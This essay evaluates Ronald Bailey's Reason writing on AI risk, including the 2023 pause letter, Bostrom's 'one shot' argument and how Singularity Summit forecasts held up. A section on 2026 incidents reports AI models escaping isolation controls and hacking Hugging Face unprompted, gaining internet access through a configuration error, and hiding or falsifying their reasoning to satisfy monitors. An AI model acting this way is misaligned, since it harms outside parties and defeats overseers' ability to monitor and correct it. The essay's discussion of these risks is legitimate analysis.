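
The July 2023 column opens with four predictions:

- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century.
- In 1968 Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s.
- In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct before 2000.
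- In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, and that war, starvation and possibly human extinction would follow.

Russell's odds amount to a 25 percent chance of survival, so humanity's survival is evidence against his forecast but does not refute it. Suppose a rival forecaster in 1963 had put the chance at 95 percent. Survival was 3.8 times as likely on the rival's forecast as on Russell's (0.95 ÷ 0.25). Someone who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards have given the rival a 79 percent chance of having been right. Someone who had trusted Russell four times as much as the rival should still have slightly preferred Russell.

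Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so any past forecast that people can check will have failed, however good the reasons for it were. Near misses are better evidence of the danger, and Bailey had reported one himself when he wrote from Oxford about the nuclear scare of 1995.

Campbell is a weak example for a different reason. Going by the date in the column, his predicted oil peak had been due only a year earlier, though Bailey had dated the failed peak to 2006 in his first response to the pause letter, *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023). Campbell was also describing what would happen after a peak, and that part of his forecast is untested if oil production never peaked.

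Ehrlich and Ripley are better examples for Bailey's argument, because many people would have been alive to see their predictions come true, and both men were badly wrong.

The best defence of Bailey's argument is that repeated failures are a good reason to discount confident forecasters, even if no single failure proves much. If four forecasters had used the same method to give humanity a 25 percent chance of surviving each of four unrelated dangers, and humanity had survived them all, the evidence would favour a rival who said 95 percent each time by about 209 to 1. Bailey's four forecasters did not share a method or a subject, so their failures count for much less than that against a computer scientist's warning, though they do show that eminent people can be very sure of disasters that never happen.

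That is a fair point against Yudkowsky. In a Time essay of 29 March 2023, quoted in the magazine Skeptic, he expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, and called this "the obvious thing that would happen". But the point is a poor reply to the pause letter, whose signatories claimed only that advanced AI "can pose profound risks".

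Bailey also chose only warnings that had proved wrong for his July column. He left out the warning about CFCs and the ozone layer, which he had accepted himself. He also dropped the failed hopeful predictions he had listed in his March article, including Moon colonies in the 1970s and 10 million driverless cars on the road. Those examples suggest that people should be unsure about both hopeful and pessimistic predictions about AI.

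### Trial and error with only one chance

Bailey also objected to the letter signatories' position that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. He said this required nearly perfect foresight, the same general objection he has to the precautionary principle.

Bailey was partly right. Nobody could have shown in advance that the car or the internet would do more good than harm, and AI has at least as many uses. But confidence that risks are manageable is a lower standard, and engineers and drug companies meet it through testing. His objection also applies more to the signatories' long-term rule than to their immediate request for a six-month pause.

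He then argued that GPT-4, though "capable and quirky", was not a superintelligence. This was true, but the signatories had asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bailey did ask whether GPT-4 might one day become a superintelligence. He cited Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in it but thought much remained to be done, and he added that it reasoned only when prompted. That limit gave little protection, because a programmer can feed a model's output back to it as the next prompt.

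He also did not think the technology had stalled. In the same column he wrote that humanity was approaching "the moment when software can truly think". In the Bostrom review he had said that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, hours or even seconds. If so, we can infer little about how much time is left from the fact that today's model is not a superintelligence.

Bailey's positive case rests on OpenAI's method. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that the company would release weaker systems and learn from them, "in order to minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". Bailey approved, writing that OpenAI was learning by trial and error instead of relying on one shot, which would take superhuman foresight.

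This treats "one shot" as a method that a sensible company can decline to use, but in Bostrom's argument it is a situation that developers cannot avoid. They can correct weak systems repeatedly, but someone will eventually switch on the first system able to resist correction, and what developers learned from the weaker ones will have to work on it. Bailey had reported this claim from Yudkowsky in 2008 and accepted Bostrom's version of it in 2014, but in 2023 he did not explain why it no longer worried him.

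Developers can still learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems. But a system too weak to resist has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Kurzweil had raised much the same problem at the 2009 Summit.

Bailey was also easier on Altman than he had been on Yudkowsky. In 2008 he called Yudkowsky's appeal for more research on friendly AI "somewhat self-serving". Altman's company stood to gain far more from avoiding a pause. Bailey mentioned that Microsoft had invested $10 billion in the company, but he did not suggest that this might influence Altman's advice.

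Bailey ended by citing Hanson, who had argued in Reason's May issue that people should not design controls for future AIs before they know how those AIs fail. Hanson conceded that one can imagine "crazy scenarios" in which today is the last chance to prevent disaster, but he thought them unrealistic, and Bailey wrote that Hanson was right.

Hanson's advice is sensible if AI improves gradually, because rules written too early would probably target the wrong problems, but it could be fatal if Bostrom is right that a sudden jump is possible. Bailey described this disagreement in 2016 and left it unresolved. In 2023 he sided with Hanson but gave no reason to think a sudden jump was unlikely.

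### Did he change his mind?

There is a good case that Bailey did not change his mind. He rejected a ban in 2007 and again in the Barrat review, both times because he thought dangerous people would continue in secret. In March 2023 he made a similar argument about China, which he thought unlikely to join a moratorium, and added that American and European laboratories were more likely to develop AI safely than laboratories under authoritarian governments. He also feared that a pause would delay large benefits while doing little for safety. On this reading, he had always feared superintelligence but did not think GPT-4 was one.

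The organisation Bailey once supported had also changed its position, and by more than he had. When he reviewed Barrat's book, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, were still trying to ensure that the first human-level AI would be friendly. By March 2023, Yudkowsky wanted to "shut it all down" and was willing to have a rogue data centre destroyed by airstrike. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026), they want governments to make AI research a crime and to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. A libertarian who supported a charity doing mathematics in 2007 could easily oppose these demands in 2023.

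But Bailey's consistent opposition to bans does not explain why he became so much less worried about the danger itself. In 2014 he examined Bostrom's reasoning and found most of it persuasive, but in 2023 he set similar warnings aside because other people had been wrong about famine, wildlife and oil. He already knew about those failed predictions when he praised Bostrom, so they were as good a reason to doubt warnings about AI in 2014 as in 2023. He had attacked environmental prophets in *Eco-Scam* in 1993 and teased Crispin Tickell about Ehrlich at the Oxford conference.

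The most likely explanation is that Bailey kept his policy and changed his standard of evidence when someone proposed a restriction he disliked. A reader could agree with Bostrom's warning and still oppose every law, whereas the pause letter included a demand for government action if the laboratories refused. Neither of Bailey's articles about the letter mentions Bostrom, and in both he attributes fear of superintelligence to *some* transhumanists without adding that he had found the case for it strong. He also didn't say what a future model would have to do for him to consider trial and error too dangerous.

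### Reason's later articles on AI danger

All of Bailey's known articles on the subject after 2016 are from 2023. His biography on Reason's author page, *Ronald Bailey*, lists books on the environment and biotechnology but none on AI.

Other Reason writers have continued the argument. *Half the public wants to pause AI* (Ibrahim, September 2026) asked why regulators should be able to measure catastrophic risk if AI companies struggle to. *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (Robby Soave, 2026) rejected the predictions of doom but urged supporters of AI not to accuse the people making those predictions of bad faith.

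Neil Chilson, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine's February/March 2026 issue, goes further than Bailey did. Bailey had accepted that a very intelligent machine would pursue goals and protect them. Chilson replies that predicting the world and steering it are separate abilities, and that Yudkowsky and Soares join them only by defining intelligence to include both. An economist, for example, can understand a market without directing it. Chilson argues that language models only predict, and that when companies turn them into agents, the parts that set goals and make plans are ordinary software that people can inspect.

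AlphaGo, which Bailey had covered ten years earlier, is a counterexample to any neat division between trained prediction and designed control. Its networks learned through training to choose winning moves, and people could not easily check how they chose. Chilson's other main argument, which is closer to Bailey's thinking, is that markets and societies are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict, so it could not steer them at will. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine could control everything, but a machine could still wreck an economy without being able to predict it.

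## How have his judgments and the forecasts he reported held up?

Bailey rarely put dates on his own predictions about AI. Most of the dates in his articles came from speakers at the Singularity Summits, so their accuracy reflects the speakers' judgment more than his, although he chose which ones to print.

### Forecasts from the Summits

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
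| Voss, 2007: AI "quite likely" in under five years | 2012 | Wrong |
| Voss, 2007: AI "almost certainly" in under ten years | 2017 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2007: a $1,000 laptop with enough power to simulate a brain | 2022 | Wrong by his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 2007: AI before 2030 | 2029 | Right on a loose definition, open on a strict one |
| Sandberg, 2009: emulation of a human brain | 2029 | Very unlikely |
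| Kurzweil, 2005 book: the Singularity before 2050 | 2049 | Too early to score |

Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., was wrong. In San Francisco he asked the audience to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 PhD scientists working day and night on ageing. By 2017 programs could beat the best human Go players, but none could do general scientific work. Bailey printed the forecast without challenging it, though he began his closing paragraph with "If the Singularity Summiteers are right".

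Whether Kurzweil's laptop forecast came true depends on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows. In *The Singularity Is Near* he put it at about ten thousand trillion calculations a second. A $1,000 laptop in 2022 could do roughly ten trillion, a thousandth of that. Some published estimates for the brain are as low as ten trillion, so the forecast could still be called right if one of those replaced Kurzweil's figure.

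Kurzweil's date for AI itself looks much better, although Bailey's article doesn't explain what would count as AI. If a machine only has to hold a conversation like a person, as in the Turing test, AI arrived years before Kurzweil's date. OpenAI, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), remarked that machines had passed the popular version of that test and that "daily life just kept going". A stricter test is whether machines can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. They had not clearly passed it by late 2026, when Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, still found no large effect on employment.

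If machines pass the stricter test by 2030, Kurzweil's forecast will have been decades closer than those of most researchers in the field. Researchers surveyed in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. But one accurate date wouldn't show that his method is sound. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu recalls reviewing well-known futurists' predictions in 2022, including Kurzweil's, and finding both the results and the reasoning generally wrong.

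Bailey explained Vernor Vinge's black-hole comparison in both Summit reports but left out Vinge's dates for the Singularity. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by that in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). His forecast is also still open, partly because it covers 25 years.

Sandberg's forecast has three years left and is unlikely to come true. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and an emulation would need to capture how the neurons behave as well as how they connect. But Bailey reported in Reason in 2009 that Sandberg expected uploaded humans only "if artificial intelligence does not get here first", and that condition has held up well.

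The speakers were also mostly wrong about how people would build AI. In 2007, Bailey had the impression that many of them wanted to raise an AI like a child. Sam Adams of IBM had led a project to give a program the abilities of a three-year-old, and argued that "the only pathway" was the one humans had walked. Ben Goertzel wanted to release virtual babies into the online world Second Life, where users would teach them. Companies instead trained neural networks on enormous collections of text, then improved them through trial and error with rewards. But most speakers were right that programmers wouldn't write out every detail by hand.

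### The survey in the Bostrom review

In his 2014 review for Reason, Bailey wrote that about 10 percent of AI researchers believed the first machine with human-level intelligence would arrive within ten years. He appears to have misread a survey that Bostrom helped run for his own book.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. So about half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance by 2022, ten years after the survey began.

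Bailey reported the probability that researchers gave as if it were the share of researchers who held the belief. If 100 researchers all saw exactly a 10 percent chance that the machine would arrive by 2022, the median answer would be 2022, but none of them would believe that it would arrive by then. If instead ten researchers were certain that it would arrive by 2022 and the other ninety thought it impossible, Bailey's sentence would be true, but the median answer would be "never".

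His number may still be roughly right by luck. In a forum thread, *[Link] Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, one reader pointed out the mistake, and another estimated from the graph of all the answers that one respondent in ten saw a 50 percent chance by about 2020 and one in ten saw a 90 percent chance by about 2030. If believing something means thinking it more likely than not, about a tenth of the respondents did expect the machine within roughly ten years.

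Bailey also reported that half of researchers expected the machine by mid-century, which fits the survey well enough. His claim that nearly all of them expected it by 2100 is too strong if he meant that they were confident, because 28 of the 170 respondents said the chance would never reach 90 percent.

"AI researchers" was also a generous description of the respondents. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and the largest group who answered, 72, came from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were already committed to pursuing it. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in the field answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused and called the questionnaire biased. However, the most-cited authors who answered gave similar dates, with a median year of 2050 for even odds.

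Bailey left out the answers most relevant to Bostrom's warning. Bostrom had suggested that superintelligence might follow human-level AI within days, but the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that it would follow within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31 percent, including 18 percent for an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 percent. These answers give some reason to doubt a sudden jump and much more reason to worry about the outcome. They were also better evidence about AI than the failed forecasts of famine and oil shortages that Bailey relied on in 2023.

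### Rivalry and the common good

Bailey was right to doubt that rival companies and countries would all agree, as Bostrom hoped, to develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all humanity". It was an easy prediction, though, since a single holdout would make it true.

Companies have readily adopted the language. OpenAI, founded a year after the review, made benefiting all of humanity its mission. But it now competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, and Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI has promised to press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but these are still only a proposal twelve years after Bostrom's book.

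In 2007, Bailey himself recommended supporting the Singularity Institute so that it could create a friendly AI first. That recommendation has worked out badly, since companies built the leading systems and the institute's founders now want governments to stop them.

### Trial and error after 2023

In July 2023, Bailey wrote that OpenAI was "properly" learning by trial and error, and he agreed with Robin Hanson that it was not yet time to regulate AI. Later events can at least partly test both claims. His advice to take AI fears "with a grain of salt" is too vague to score because he gave no odds.

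Bailey can point to more than three years without a catastrophe, and to large benefits. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July, so customers evidently find the technology useful. A six-month pause would have ended in the autumn of 2023, nearly three years before the most serious known incidents, and nothing since then shows that the pause would have prevented them.

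Those incidents are much harder to reconcile with his confidence in the method. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

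Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again.

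OpenAI's next steps look a lot like Bailey's method. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. No law had forced it to stop training. The exercise also uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released updated versions only after OpenAI's disclosure. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had organised its safeguards into separate stages for research, internal use and public release.

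But people can learn from an error only if they notice it. Some of the more than two dozen sources Mills spoke to described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Reuters reported that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched its production safeguards. In 2009, Bailey reported a similar warning from Kurzweil, who objected that a machine under observation could pretend to be friendly. That warning has held up better than most of the dates predicted at the same conferences.

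Mills's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. But OpenAI's public position has moved a long way in the same direction. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the technique of rewarding a model for success. This is close to the pause letter's demand for confidence in advance, which Bailey had rejected. OpenAI also wrote that "now is the time for action on AI policy", almost the reverse of the sentence from Hanson that Bailey endorsed.

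OpenAI was Bailey's main example of a developer that could manage the risks by learning as it went, but it now wants governments to act urgently. Bailey could reply that he was writing about 2023, and that OpenAI learned from its failures before asking for rules. The company also wants governments to start with basic safeguards and strengthen them through experience, which is trial and error applied to law. A libertarian might add that large companies often welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

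Bailey's case against the 2023 pause has held up better than his case against regulation. Neither the absence of a catastrophe nor the recent incidents settle his disagreement with Bostrom, because Bostrom's argument was about machines that far exceed people in nearly every field. According to Mills, even the unreleased models are not that capable yet.

Todd's results complicate Bailey's argument about foresight as well. He scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and the "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, did worst. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of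 the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Less than two years later, Mills reported, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove one of those, the Riemann hypothesis.

Bailey was right that people are terrible at foresight. He took this as a reason to worry less about AI, but recent forecasts have mostly erred by expecting AI abilities to arrive later than they did. If abilities arrive sooner than expected, developers have less time to use his preferred method, which is to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

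### Long lives, climate and the limits to growth

Outside AI, the boldest hope in *Liberation Biology* is for healthy lives of 200 years or more. It will take the longest to test, since nobody born in the year the book appeared has turned 22. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122, still holds the record for the longest human life.

Bailey was wrong about climate change and late to correct himself, but he did so publicly. In 2002 he edited *Global Warming and Other Eco-Myths*, with a subtitle that accused environmentalists of using "false science to scare us to death". A year earlier, the United Nations climate panel had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In 2005 Bailey announced that new data had convinced him the earth was warming and that human activity was the likely cause. Two years later he wrote in Reason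 that "climate change Pollyannaism is no longer looking very tenable". He has also endorsed a carbon tax, a policy many libertarians dislike, as one possible remedy.

He has been less careful with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that used a computer model to argue that economic growth would run into physical limits. In a 1989 Forbes article, he accused the book of forecasting that, if growth kept to its 1972 pace, supplies of gold would be exhausted by 1981, those of tin by 1987 and those of petroleum by 1992, with copper, lead and natural gas all gone a year later. He repeated the charge in *Eco-Scam*. The chemist Ugo Bardi replied in 2008 that Bailey's accusations were "just plain wrong".

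Bailey's dates come from a table in the 1972 book that estimates how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. It gives nine years for gold and 20 for petroleum, or 1981 and 1992. With five times the known reserves, to allow for new discoveries, the estimates rise to 29 years for gold and 50 for petroleum. The calculations were meant to show how quickly exponential growth can use up a fixed stock. The book's standard computer run had growth collapsing in the twenty-first century.

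Bardi was therefore right that the book did not predict what Bailey said it did. Bailey mentioned the assumption about growth but left out the equally important one that nobody would find any more gold or oil. Yet the dates implied by the longer estimates have also passed, 2001 for gold and 2022 for petroleum, and the world still produces plenty of both. That supports Bailey's broader point that known reserves are a poor guide to future scarcity. He could have made it without presenting a conditional calculation as a failed prediction, much as he later presented Müller and Bostrom's probabilities as a count of people who held a view.
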